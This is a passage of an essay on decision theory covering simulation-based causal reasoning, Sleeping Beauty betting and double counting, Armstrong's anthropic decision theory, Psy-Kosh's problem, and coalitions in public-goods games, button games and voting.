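| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | Dorothea gets 3 | Dorothea gets 0 |
| Dorothea defects | Dorothea gets 5 | Dorothea gets 2 |

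Theodora reasons much like Dorothea but is more indecisive, so even when Dorothea is certain to cooperate or to defect, Theodora still leaves something to chance. On each occasion she cooperates with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her, so her policy has an ex ante value of

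V(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

The value is highest when p is about 0.88.

Dorothea can describe Theodora as simulating her, although nobody in the story does. In this description, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, copies the majority choice with probability 5/6, and does the opposite with probability 1/6. This reproduces F(p) exactly. With two occasions, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by thirding she assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated.

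If she is simulated, her cooperation matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that occasion by 2/3. Theodora must also cooperate on the other occasion, which she does with probability F(p). Dorothea's overall gain from cooperating is therefore

6/7 × 3 × (4/3)p(1 − p) × F(p) − 1/7 × 2

This is zero when p is about 0.36, which is the worst policy, or about 0.88, which is the best, so she can endorse either. She can also endorse always defecting, since one simulated vote for cooperation would then change nothing. The method finds the best policy, but again gives her no reason to choose it over the others.

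Cooper and colleagues then work out which dependence functions allow a description of this kind. A fixed number of simulations can reproduce F only if F is a polynomial that has no negative coefficients when written in terms of the probabilities of the acts. For Theodora, those terms are powers of p and 1 − p:

F(p) = (1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³

Other links are not polynomials. In another version of the story, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. The probability that Theodora cooperates on both occasions is also 0.8p + 0.1, so on each occasion she cooperates with probability F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1), a square root that no fixed number of simulations can produce.

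If F is at least continuous, so that small changes in the agent's policy never make it jump, simulations can approximate it to any accuracy. Theodora might run N simulations and apply F to the fraction that cooperate. When N is large enough, Dorothea can endorse only always cooperating, which is also the best policy in this version. In general, as N grows, some sequence of endorsed policies approaches the ex ante optimal ones.

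If F is also differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope at every point, Dorothea doesn't need the approximation. To decide whether to depart from a policy, she needs to know only what a small departure would do, so her imagined simulations have to match F only near the policy she expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues also present a rule that leaves out the simulations and weights each process by how strongly it responds to the agent's policy. They call it Generalised Generalised Thirding. In the square-root version, one choice of weights gives Dorothea a probability of 5/6 of being Theodora on one of her two occasions, and 1/6 of being herself. Cooperating then gains her

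5/6 × 3 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

so she cooperates. Whenever F is differentiable, a causal reasoner who uses this rule can endorse every ex ante optimal policy.

The approach fails for some discontinuous links, where a tiny change in the agent's policy has a large effect. Suppose a predictor fills the box if the agent is certain to take one box, but leaves it empty if there is any chance that she will take both. Her best policy is to take one box with certainty, but the proof for exact copies doesn't apply, because it compares a policy with slightly different ones, and here even a slight difference leaves the box empty. For at least one problem with a discontinuous link, Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs would let a causal reasoner endorse the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist,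 thinks her act makes the copy's matching act more likely, and gives no probability to situations that can't arise. They also show that their results require the processes to randomise independently each time they act.

### Selfish simulations and twins who know who they are

In all these calculations, an agent who suspects that she is a simulation acts for the benefit of the real agent. Carlsmith objects that she may not care. The predictor will presumably shut the simulation down as soon as it has chosen, and no amount of money in somebody else's box will help it. If each chooser cares only about herself, one-boxing gains her nothing if she is simulated and costs her $1,000 if she is real:

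0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$500

A selfish causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes. A selfish evidential decision theorist still takes one, because if she is real, taking one box is evidence that box B is full.

Aaronson assumes that the simulation's goal is to enrich the person in the real world. Neal accepts the selfish calculation but finds the selfishness bizarre, because the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real agent and can't rule out being her. He also doubts that such selfishness is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future self.

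A selfish person can reply that her future self will develop out of her and remember her life, whereas the simulation and the real agent only share a past, and neither will become the other. Caring about her future self but not about the other instance may be unattractive, but it isn't obviously confused. Carlsmith adds that decision theorists don't usually object to what an agent wants. If a causal decision theorist needs a particular kind of altruism to take one box, her theory recommends one-boxing only to agents who have that altruism.

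The twin prisoner's dilemma makes the problem clearer, because the twins are selfish by stipulation. Suppose each is unsure which twin she is. Defecting gives her another $1,000 whichever she is, so her doubt makes no difference and she defects. Her doubt would matter if both twins wanted money only for the twin in the left-hand room. Each would have an even chance of being the right-hand twin, whose cooperation gives the left-hand twin $1 million, so cooperating would be better by $499,500 in expectation, as in Newcomb's problem. So the simulation argument depends as much on the shared goal as on the doubt.

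Carlsmith also describes twins who know which one they are because their hats differ in colour. They may even want different things, because someone changed one twin's values during the copying. He thinks they should still cooperate if their choices are closely enough linked and the benefits of cooperation are large enough. A causal decision theorist who knows she has the blue hat can't reach that conclusion through uncertainty about which twin she is.

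Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, even if it isn't a simulation of her. That would extend the method to the twins, but Dorothea would then have to assign a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation that nobody is running, although she remembers robbing the bank and knows her own name. Her self-locating beliefs would serve to include her twin's dependence on her in a causal calculation, rather than to describe anything she is unsure of. Someone who rejects acausal influence has no evident reason to adopt such beliefs. The mathematical result is that suitable beliefs often exist, which doesn't establish that an agent with Dorothea's evidence should hold them.

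Carlsmith's remaining objection is that a predictor might not simulate anyone, but instead study the agent's genes or watch many people who resemble her. Neal would take both boxes in such cases. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians in which a predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by consulting church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. An agent there has no reason to think she is being simulated, and Neal holds that the link between her choice and the box gives her no more reason to take one box than the smoking lesion gives her to quit smoking. He thinks only a detailed simulation could be right 99.99% of the time. If so, CDT recommends one-boxing in the cases where it seems most compelling.

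This is a consistent defence of CDT, but it relies on two claims. The first is that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. If it isn't, a chooser who knows she is conscious also knows she is real, and Neal would then treat the simulation like the library records. The second is that nearly perfect prediction takes a simulation detailed enough to have doubts of its own. A reader of Aaronson's essay objected that the predictor has to forecast only which boxes the agent takes, which may involve a small part of her brain. Aaronson answered that she could let any memory or feeling decide. But if she doesn't, a predictor like Nate Soares's Omicron can follow the few steps of her reasoning without creating anyone who wonders whether she is real. A causal decision theorist then takes both boxes, while an FDT agent still takes one.

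## How much credit one instance may take

A causal reasoner who is unsure which instance she is counts only what her own act brings about, whereas an agent who chooses as if for every instance counts what all the instances bring about together. If the number of instances depends on something the second agent doesn't know, such as a coin toss, she can count that number twice, once in her beliefs about where she is and again in what she takes her choice to achieve.

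Suppose ten people who reason alike must all vote for a policy before it passes. Each could see her vote as deciding whether everyone gets the policy, or she could credit herself with a tenth of the result. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Anthropics* (2012), Stuart Armstrong calls it "total responsibility" when each instance counts the whole joint result and "divided responsibility" when each counts only its share.

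### Sleeping Beauty's bets

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday however it lands. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell one waking from another. Halfers say that when she wakes, she should still give tails a probability of 1/2, because she already knew she would wake. Thirders say she should give it 2/3, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails.

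Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, adds a bet. At every waking, Beauty may pay £x for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she can see that a policy of buying would get her two coupons after tails and one worthless coupon after heads. Its expected value is

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − (3/2)x

so she would want to buy at any price below £2/3. At that price she risks £2 for every £1 she stands to gain, which means betting on tails at odds of 2 to 1.

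A thirder who has just woken and counts only the coupon in front of her reaches the same limit, since 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x is zero when x is 2/3. But suppose she also reasons that she will choose alike at both wakings, and credits her present choice with both coupons. Then she calculates

2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 4/3 − (5/3)x

and will pay up to 80p, which is odds of 4 to 1. Her probability already favours tails by 2 to 1 because tails brings two wakings, and now she doubles the stakes for the same reason. Writers on the subject call this double counting. If the coupons cost 75p, she buys them and expects to gain, although the policy loses 12.5p on average.

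| Probability rule | Counts one coupon (divided responsibility) | Counts both coupons (total responsibility) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfing | Pays up to 50p, odds 1 to 1 | Pays up to 67p, odds 2 to 1 |
| Thirding | Pays up to 67p, odds 2 to 1 | Pays up to 80p, odds 4 to 1 |

An EDT agent naturally counts both coupons, because buying one is evidence that she buys the other. FDT has the same difficulty, because it also treats one decision as determining what many instances do.

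The same thing can happen without amnesia. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses an example from Paul Christiano in which an agent gives a mathematical statement a probability of one half. Her calculator, which is wrong 1% of the time, then reports that the statement is true, so she should bet on it at odds of 99 to 1. But suppose the universe is large enough to contain many copies of her, each with a calculator and the same bet, and that she cares equally about all their winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see the report she saw, and if it is false, only 1% do. If she treats all their bets as her own, the stakes are 99 times higher when the statement is true, so she will bet at odds of 9,801 to 1 (99 × 99).

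### Repairs and their costs

Betting at the wrong odds can lead to a guaranteed loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they lose her money whatever happens. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives one that Rachael Briggs devised against a thirder who counts both bets. With convenient numbers, it works like this:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
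|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Wins $17 | Loses $14 |
| Each waking | Loses $19 | Wins $6 |
| Total | Loses $2 | Loses $2 |

Sunday's bet is worth $1.50 to her. When she wakes, she values the other bet at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, so she accepts that too.

A halfer who counts only one bet has the opposite problem. On Sunday, she would accept a bet that wins $16 on tails and loses $15 on heads, and at each waking she would accept one that wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Together, the bets lose her $4 whichever way the coin lands. Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book of this form, which many philosophers take as an argument against halfing. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) replies that it works only against halfers who follow CDT. An evidential halfer knows that if she accepts the waking bet, she will lose $10 twice after tails, so she refuses it. The essay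 concludes that Beauty should keep halfing and give up CDT.

The table of coupon prices therefore shows two ways for Beauty to bet at 2 to 1. She can keep assigning heads a probability of 1/3 and count only her own bet, which is the causal method that Cooper and colleagues try to extend beyond exact copies. But she then also defects against her twin. Or she can count both bets and stop updating on the fact that she is awake now. She would then rule out a possible world only if nobody in it has her present evidence.

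That restriction on updating is severe. In the calculator case, someone sees the report "true" whether or not the statement is true, so an agent who follows the rule must keep the statement's probability at one half even while she looks at the report. She still bets at 99 to 1 because she counts the copies, but her probability no longer measures her confidence.

An agent choosing for all her copies may also have to disregard things she has proved. Suppose she gives each of two independent statements a probability of one half, and may bet that both are true. Half of her copies try to prove one statement and half try to prove the other, and they succeed whenever the statement is true. She proves hers, so the chance that both are true is now one half. If both are true, all the copies find a proof and bet, but if only hers is true, only half do. If she uses her new probability and also counts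 every copy's bet, she gets odds of 2 to 1 that both are true, although the best policy chosen beforehand would have used even odds.

This restriction doesn't always prevent a sure loss, either. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* cites a case by Vincent Conitzer in which an evidential reasoner accepts a Dutch book even if she is a halfer. Her act at one waking is evidence about her act at another where she sees something different but symmetrical, like the twins in red and blue rooms.

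The essay argues that no repair is needed. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only Sunday's bet, which avoids the guaranteed loss. If she can't, then on waking she believes that tails is likely and that her choice settles two bets, and according to the essay she has no reason to ignore either fact. The essay also argues against choosing a probability rule for its effect on betting. Double counting arises only if she follows EDT and cares about her other waking, and it would be strange if the probability of tails depended on her decision theory or on what she cares about.

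The point about belief is strong, since how a coin landed doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. But it doesn't make the bets any better. On Sunday, Beauty would pay up to $3.50 to stop herself from accepting the later bet, like a causal decision theorist who pays in the morning to prevent a choice she will think rational in the afternoon. An updateless agent avoids this by choosing her policy with Sunday's probabilities, whatever she believes when she wakes.

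### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong tries to find the right act without deciding what Beauty should believe. He uses only the probabilities an outsider would give, such as 1/2 for each side of the coin. On Sunday, Beauty wants to buy a coupon at every later waking if it costs less than £2/3, and Armstrong assumes that an agent can hold herself to an earlier decision if she remembers it and still has the same preferences. In another version, a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails, so there is no Sunday on which to decide. Armstrong argues that the history of a problem makes no difference if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same, so these people should also buy below £2/3.

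Armstrong then extends the method to agents who aren't identical. A "linking" restricts which combinations of decisions the agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads them to make it true. Twins who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believed they would choose differently, they would still reason identically and choose alike, so that belief would be false. An agent following anthropic decision theory (ADT) accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and maximises expected utility given that linking. Armstrong describes ADT as the version of UDT and FDT for self-location problems.

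Some linkings cover only part of a problem. Suppose two agents each have a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which would make it worth 5p more to them. They can still rely on deciding alike if the price is below 67p or above 72p, but not if it falls in between. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different interests should divide the gains from a linking, so ADT is incomplete where they would have to bargain.

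Once the agents count every linked decision, the price they should pay depends on whose gains they care about. In Armstrong's example, a coin landing heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or an otherwise identical Snow White, each with probability 1/4, and tails creates both, with probability 1/2. The table shows what a policy of buying is worth to Sleeping Beauty in each case.

| What she values | Heads, she exists | Heads, Snow White exists | Tails, both exist | Highest price |
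|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's winnings added together | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
| Everyone's winnings on average | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Only the winnings of her own body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Her own winnings, or those of whoever exists in her place | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

A total altruist, who adds up everyone's winnings, bets like a thirder because tails benefits two people. An average altruist, who averages them, bets like a halfer. Selfishness can mean two things, because it is unclear whether Beauty should care about a heads world that contains Snow White instead of her. If only her own body matters, her expected gains and losses are half the total altruist's, so the most she will pay for the bet is the same. If she values a psychological duplicate in her place as much as herself, she bets like an average altruist. Armstrong suspects that selfishness isn't a stable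 idea. His treatment of selfish agents also relies on the principle that agents facing the same linked outcomes should act alike, which he admits a causal decision theorist could reject.

The most the averaging altruist will pay also depends on how many bystanders she includes in the average. Her limit is 50p with no bystanders and about 65p with ten, and it approaches 67p as the number grows. Halfers have a similar problem, since their probabilities can depend on their reference class, the group of observers from which they treat themselves as randomly drawn.

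Armstrong applies ADT to Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who is certain that the universe is vast because a vast universe would contain more people like him. Suppose that a small universe contains one such philosopher and a large one contains a trillion trillion, and that physics favours neither. A thirder would bet on the large universe at a trillion trillion to one. Under ADT, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because he collects only one prize in either universe. A philosopher who adds up everyone's winnings accepts the enormous odds, because a trillion trillion philosophers would collect if the universe is large. He does not have to claim to know which universe he lives in, which makes the bet easier to accept but leaves the size of the universe unknown.

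Armstrong's reason for avoiding these probabilities is that he thinks an agent's choices can't reveal them. He claims that a thirder with divided responsibility acts like a halfer with total responsibility. Let P(w) be an outsider's probability for world w, N(w) the number of instances in it, and V(w) the value of what they achieve together. Thirding multiplies the weight of a world by N(w), and dividing responsibility divides the value by the same number:

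P(w) × N(w) × V(w)/N(w) = P(w) × V(w)

The right-hand side is what halfers with total responsibility calculate. He also claims, a little more cautiously, that evidential halfers generally act like causal thirders. Both claims hold for Beauty's coupons, where anyone who pays up to 67p fits three different descriptions.

Dividing responsibility also removes the double counting. But a decision theory is supposed to help an agent achieve her goals, and it isn't obvious why a share of the credit should matter to someone who only wants the result. The division also depends on getting N(w) right, and it isn't always clear which people to count.

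### Psy-Kosh's problem

A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as Psy-Kosh devised a problem to show that the trouble doesn't depend on copies or amnesia. In the version in *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, ten people who want to help the same charity wait in separate rooms while an organiser tosses a fair coin. After heads, he picks one of them at random as a decider. After tails, he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many there are, and every decider must say "yea" or "nay". The charity then receives:

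| Deciders' answers | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All nay | $700 | $700 |
| Mixed | Cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would choose "nay", which guarantees $700, while "yea" has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550.

Now one of them learns that she is a decider. Her chance of hearing this was 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, so tails now has a probability of 0.9. If she assumes that the other deciders will answer as she does, then

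yea: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910

nay: $700

and she says "yea". Every other decider makes the same calculation, so the charity receives $550 on average instead of $700.

The probability of 0.9 is correct. One reader imagines an outsider who opens a door at random and then chooses for the whole group. If she finds a decider, she should choose "yea", for an expected $910, and otherwise "nay". This strategy is worth $805 on average, because what she finds is evidence about the coin. If the organiser instead always led her to a decider's door, finding a decider would give her no such evidence. The deciders as a group are in that position, since somebody hears "you are a decider" in every game. Another reader points out that after heads, nine people correctly infer how the coin landed, but the one person who is misled makes the decision.

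The mistake lies in combining that probability with full credit for the donation. After tails, nine people each count the same $1,000. If each counts only her share, the figures become

yea: 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110

nay: 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

and she says "nay". These are in the same proportion as $550 and $700. If every decider instead received the full sum to keep, "yea" would be worth $455 to each person beforehand and "nay" $350, so updating would not reverse the plan. There would then be nine prizes after tails, and nobody would be counting another person's.

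A causal reasoner holds the other answers fixed, so she can endorse either the better plan or the worse one, depending on what she expects the others to say. If she expects them to say "nay", then "nay" is worth $700 and "yea" only $10. If she expects them to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only $70.

### Testing the equivalence

Psy-Kosh's problem is also a counterexample to Armstrong's claim that the two pairs of rules agree. All ten people exist however the coin lands, and each knows who she is, so being chosen is ordinary evidence, and both halfers and thirders put tails at 0.9. A halfer with total responsibility says "yea" because she values it at $910 and "nay" at $700, while a thirder with divided responsibility says "nay" because she values "yea" at $110 and "nay" at $140.

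A reader who raised this objection with Armstrong explained why the cancellation fails. Thirding weights a world by the number of people in it who share the agent's evidence and can't tell which of them they are, while responsibility has to be divided among the people whose decisions are linked. These two groups are the same for Beauty. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the decisions of nine deciders are linked, but each can tell herself apart from the others by name.

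Armstrong accepted that the groups can differ, and gave this as his reason for preferring ADT. He also agreed that the equivalence requires a suitable reference class. If a halfer compares herself only with deciders, learning that she is one gives her no evidence about the coin. She keeps tails at 1/2, compares $550 with $700 and says "nay", as the claim requires. But she has to disregard the fact that she in particular might not have been chosen. The equivalence therefore holds only if the reference class is picked to match the linked decisions, which means working out who is linked before assigning any probabilities. ADT starts from the links and compares $550 with $700 directly.

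*SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* gives a more extreme version, in which a million people face a coin with one chance in a thousand of landing heads. After heads, the organiser asks all of them to answer H or T. After tails, he asks one at random. The world survives if everyone answers H after heads, or if the person he asks answers T after tails. Anyone he asks can be about 99.9% sure that the coin landed heads, and if she assumes that everyone will answer alike, H looks best. But if they all reason this way, the world survives only one time in a thousand, compared with 999 times in a thousand if they all answer T.

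The essay defends T by considering the cases where the organiser asks somebody else instead of her. That person thinks as she does, so the same reasoning produces the answer there too. Being asked makes those cases unlikely for her, but her reasoning still determines the answer in them. A reader objected, about a version with only one person, that someone might care only about the world she knows she is in. The author agreed that such a person should answer H, because a decision theory should take people's values as given. That exception hardly applies to Psy-Kosh's donors, who want the charity to have the money whichever of them the organiser asks.

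## Coalitions: when only some of the players are linked

Psy-Kosh's ten donors all reason alike, so each can treat her answer as everybody's. In most groups, a player shares her way of deciding with only some of the others, and the rest will act the same way whatever she chooses. Players whose choices are linked closely enough to count as one choice form a coalition, even if they have never met or agreed on anything. What the coalition can achieve depends on its size and on the game.

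### A public good

Suppose n players each decide whether to contribute to a public good. A contribution costs its giver c and gives b to every player, including the giver. k of the players run the same algorithm on the same information, and m of the others will contribute regardless of what the k players do. Each player cares only about her own payoff.

If the coalition contributes, each member gets (k + m)b − c. If it doesn't, each gets mb. The difference is

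kb − c

so a member who chooses for all k contributes when kb exceeds c. A member who chooses causally, for herself alone, treats the other k − 1 contributions as fixed. Her own contribution gives her b and costs her c, so she contributes only if b exceeds c.

Let b be 0.05 and c be 1. A causal reasoner never contributes, because she would lose 0.95 by doing so. For a member who chooses for the whole coalition, whether to contribute depends on k.

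| Linked players | Effect on each member if the coalition contributes | Effect on each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 30 | +0.50 | +1.50 |

The coalition breaks even at 20 members. This threshold doesn't depend on the total number of players, so 30 linked players should contribute whether there are 70 outsiders or 70 million.

Outsiders do better than members, since they benefit from the good without contributing to it. A member of the group of thirty would gain 0.95 if she alone could stop contributing, but any reasoning that led her to stop would also lead the other 29 to stop. Choosing as one of a coalition therefore makes contributing worthwhile for its members, even though outsiders can still free ride on them.

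A member who doesn't know k can use its expected value, because each contribution adds the same amount. If she assigns probability 0.6 to a coalition of 30 members, herself included, and 0.4 to one of 10, the expected number is 22 and contributing gains her 0.10 on average.

The link makes less difference to someone who cares about everybody. With 100 players, one contribution produces total benefits of 5 at a cost of 1, so a causal reasoner who adds up everyone's payoffs contributes even without a coalition. The link matters more when a single contribution usually achieves nothing.

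### Three buttons

*Operationalizing FDT* describes a case in which someone simulates an agent three times in identical circumstances. Each instance can press a green button, which costs the agent $1, and if at least two of them press, she receives $1,000. A deterministic agent's instances all do the same thing, so she ends up with either $997 or nothing. A causal reasoner who expects neither of the other instances to press thinks pressing would waste a dollar, because one press isn't enough. She thinks the same if she expects both to press, because two presses are already enough. She would press only if she thought it likely enough that exactly one of the others would press, which can't happen if all three are deterministic copies.

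In a variant, pressing is free, but the agent loses $1 if exactly one instance presses. This penalty deters a causal reasoner who expects the others to do nothing, even though deterministic copies can never incur it. The essay calls this totally unreasonable, but concedes that FDT also reasons about impossible situations.

Readers of the essay asked what happens if the instances can randomise and the prize is only 5. All costs and winnings go into a common purse, so the joint payoff is 0 if nobody presses, −1 if one does, 3 if two do and 2 if all three do. If each presses independently with probability P, the expected joint payoff is

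V(P) = −1 × 3P(1 − P)² + 3 × 3P²(1 − P) + 2 × P³

= −3P + 15P² − 10P³

Its slope is −3 + 30P − 30P², which is zero when P(1 − P) = 0.1. The payoff is lowest, about −0.16, at P ≈ 0.113 and highest, about 2.16, at P ≈ 0.887. This maximum is slightly better than the 2 the instances get by always pressing, because they sometimes leave out the superfluous third press, though they also risk leaving out one too many.

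Now suppose that one instance considers departing from this policy alone. Her press wins the prize only if exactly one of the others presses, so it is worth

5 × 2P(1 − P) − 1 = 10P(1 − P) − 1

At P = 0.887, this is zero. Her expected payoff is still 2.16 whether she never presses or always presses. One reader calculated 2.26 for never pressing and concluded that she should hold back, but another found an arithmetic error. No member gains by deviating alone, so a causal reasoner can endorse the best policy, as the theorem about exact copies and ex ante optimal policies predicts.

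She can also endorse nobody pressing, because a lone presser loses 1 and wins nothing. Everyone pressing for certain is not stable, because two presses are enough and any one member could raise the joint payoff from 2 to 3 by holding back. But if all three hold back for that reason, they get nothing.

Never pressing is also more stable than the best policy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove a result about games in which all players receive the same payoff. If interchangeable players follow one strategy, and no slightly different shared strategy does better, then no player can improve the payoff by changing only her own strategy. But if the shared strategy involves chance, then apart from some special cases, several players can improve on it by making small changes in different directions. In the button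 game, if one instance raises its probability of pressing from 0.887 to 0.987 and another lowers its probability to 0.787, while the third stays at 0.887, the joint payoff rises by about 0.04. No small change of any kind improves on never pressing, even though that policy is worth 2.16 less.

This kind of instability may be common. In randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five acts, Emmons and colleagues found that the best shared strategy they could identify was randomized in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

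The best outcome in the button game is 3, with two presses and one abstention. Three identical instances can't reliably achieve this, because they have no way to settle which one should abstain. But suppose only two are linked and the third is an outsider who never presses. The two linked players can both press with certainty and get 3, and neither they nor the outsider could improve on this alone. Here a coalition of two does better than a coalition of three, because the third player's act doesn't have to match theirs.

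Dividing up the work isn't always worth attempting. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots receive a payoff of 1 if they all choose act a, and very slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b while the rest choose c. Any other combination earns nothing. If each robot chose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one would choose b only 39% of the time, so identical robots should all choose a.

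### People sorted by a predictor

In the public-goods and button games, a member's choice bears on what other members do, but in an example from 2025 it bears on who the other players are. An algorithm observes people for many years, identifies each as a cooperator or a defector, and groups cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors. The members of each group then play a prisoner's dilemma without talking to each other. Each person wins $100 if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects. If only some defect, the defectors get $200 each and the cooperators get nothing.

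A player never does worse by defecting if we hold fixed her group and what its other members do. If the others all cooperate, she gets $200 instead of $100. If only some cooperate, she gets $200 instead of nothing. If they all defect, she gets nothing either way.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when calculated with conditional probabilities. Suppose each group has ten members, half the population are identified as cooperators, and 99% of people independently act as the algorithm predicts. A player who cooperates is probably in a group of cooperators, where all nine others cooperate about 91% of the time. Cooperating is then worth about $90 and defecting about $19. Most of the $19 comes from groups of defectors in which somebody else unexpectedly cooperates.

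The example's author argues that the player has no free choice in this set-up. If she can decide freely, she can be a cooperator until the last moment and then switch, and if she can't, she has nothing to decide. But someone who would switch at the last moment is a defector in this game, and an algorithm good enough to predict the switch would have put her with the other defectors. For those who think a predictable choice can still be free, accurate sorting is no reason to defect or to stop deliberating.

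As in Newcomb's problem, FDT's recommendation depends on how the prediction works. The player should cooperate if the algorithm reconstructs her reasoning about this dilemma, and defect if it relies only on the tendency of punctual people to cooperate. Even if it does reconstruct her reasoning, she isn't choosing for the other nine, who may cooperate for different reasons and would do so whatever she chose. A high correlation among the members of a group is therefore not enough to show that they form a coalition.

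### Voting

In a large election, nobody knows how many people are linked. *Rationality of voting in elections* describes a region where Kodos beat Kang by 50,833 votes to 50,220. One more vote for Kang would have changed nothing, so a causal reasoner may decide not to spend an hour reading about the candidates and another driving to the polling place. But suppose that 614 of Kang's supporters stayed at home for this reason. If they had all voted, they would have spent 1,228 hours and reversed the result. A coalition of 300 would have spent 600 hours without changing it. The expected size of the coalition was enough to go by in the case of the public good, but a voter needs to know the probability that the coalition is large enough to reverse the result.

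Causal reasoners can have a reason to vote too. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites an estimate that a voter in an American swing state has at most a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, that chance is worth $3,000 to someone who cares about all of them equally. In a safe state, the chance is far smaller. The essay's example is a voter in New Jersey, where forecasters give the better candidate more than a 99% chance of winning. It argues that under EDT she may still have good reason to vote, because her decision is evidence about what similar people will do in states where the result is open.

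Its evidence is that people with the same education, background and party tend to vote alike. That shows a correlation, but perhaps not the kind she needs. *Grafstein: An evidential decision theory of turnout*, a set of notes on Robert Grafstein's 1991 theory, discusses his example of someone trying to find a colleague who is walking between his home and his office. The searcher takes the route he likes best and finds his colleague, because the two men have similar tastes. But if he deliberately took a route he disliked, he would have no reason to expect the colleague to switch as well. Likewise, someone who is inclined to stay at home but forces herself to vote may learn little about people who share her inclination.

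The objection is strong against a coalition defined by demographic traits. It is weaker if the other people have the same inclination and are also considering the same argument for overriding it, since they then share the argument too, but that group is much smaller. *Rationality of voting in elections* considers the possibility that people who vote because they have studied logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT, are so few that they shouldn't bother. It also suggests a reply. Most people already feel that they should vote because it would matter if everyone like them stayed at home. Studying the theory may only remove a causal reasoner's objection to that thought, in which case she rejoins a large group.

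The group may also change between parts of a decision. A voter could be linked to one set of people when deciding whether to vote and to a smaller set when deciding whom to vote for. If she overcomes her reluctance to go out in the rain, supporters of the other candidate may do so too, and a coalition that adds a thousand votes to each side achieves nothing. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that the two sides are unlikely to cancel exactly. That is true, but the effect on the result depends on the difference between them, which may be small or may favour the other side. The essay accepts that EDT would tell a voter to stay at home if her abstention were evidence that more of her opponents than her allies would abstain.

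EDT has a stranger implication for someone who votes more or less at random and has always backed the loser. Her voting for the worse candidate is evidence that the better one will win, so EDT implies that she should vote for the worse one. Under FDT, her record gives her no reason to do so unless something connects her reasoning to other people's votes.

Opinions differ on how much a voter's existing information weakens the link between her choice and other people's. According to *Rationality of voting in elections*, an evidential reasoner has already seen how many people like her voted in the past, so her own vote tells her little more. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* answers that such information may reveal how closely her choices track other people's. Both can be right, because past turnout tells her roughly how many people will vote but may not tell her how that number would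 differ if she decided differently.

If a whole electorate were linked, it would be wasteful for everyone to vote. As in the button game, its members could randomise. If each person voted with probability one in ten, a candidate preferred by 60% of 100,000 people would still be almost certain to win, and only about 10,000 people would vote. But in the contest between Kang and Kodos, the wrong candidate would win about a quarter of the time with a sample that small.

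*The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote* extends the search for coalition members to distant civilisations. Its author, a Swede who had never voted in a parliamentary election, used to answer the question "what if everyone thought like you?" by saying that almost nobody does. The author now thinks the universe may be large enough to contain whole civilisations of people who do, and whose democracies would collapse if none of them voted. This would make the coalition enormous, but the benefits would go to those civilisations. The argument therefore gives a reason to vote to someone who cares about distant democracies, but little reason to someone who cares only about how Sweden is governed.

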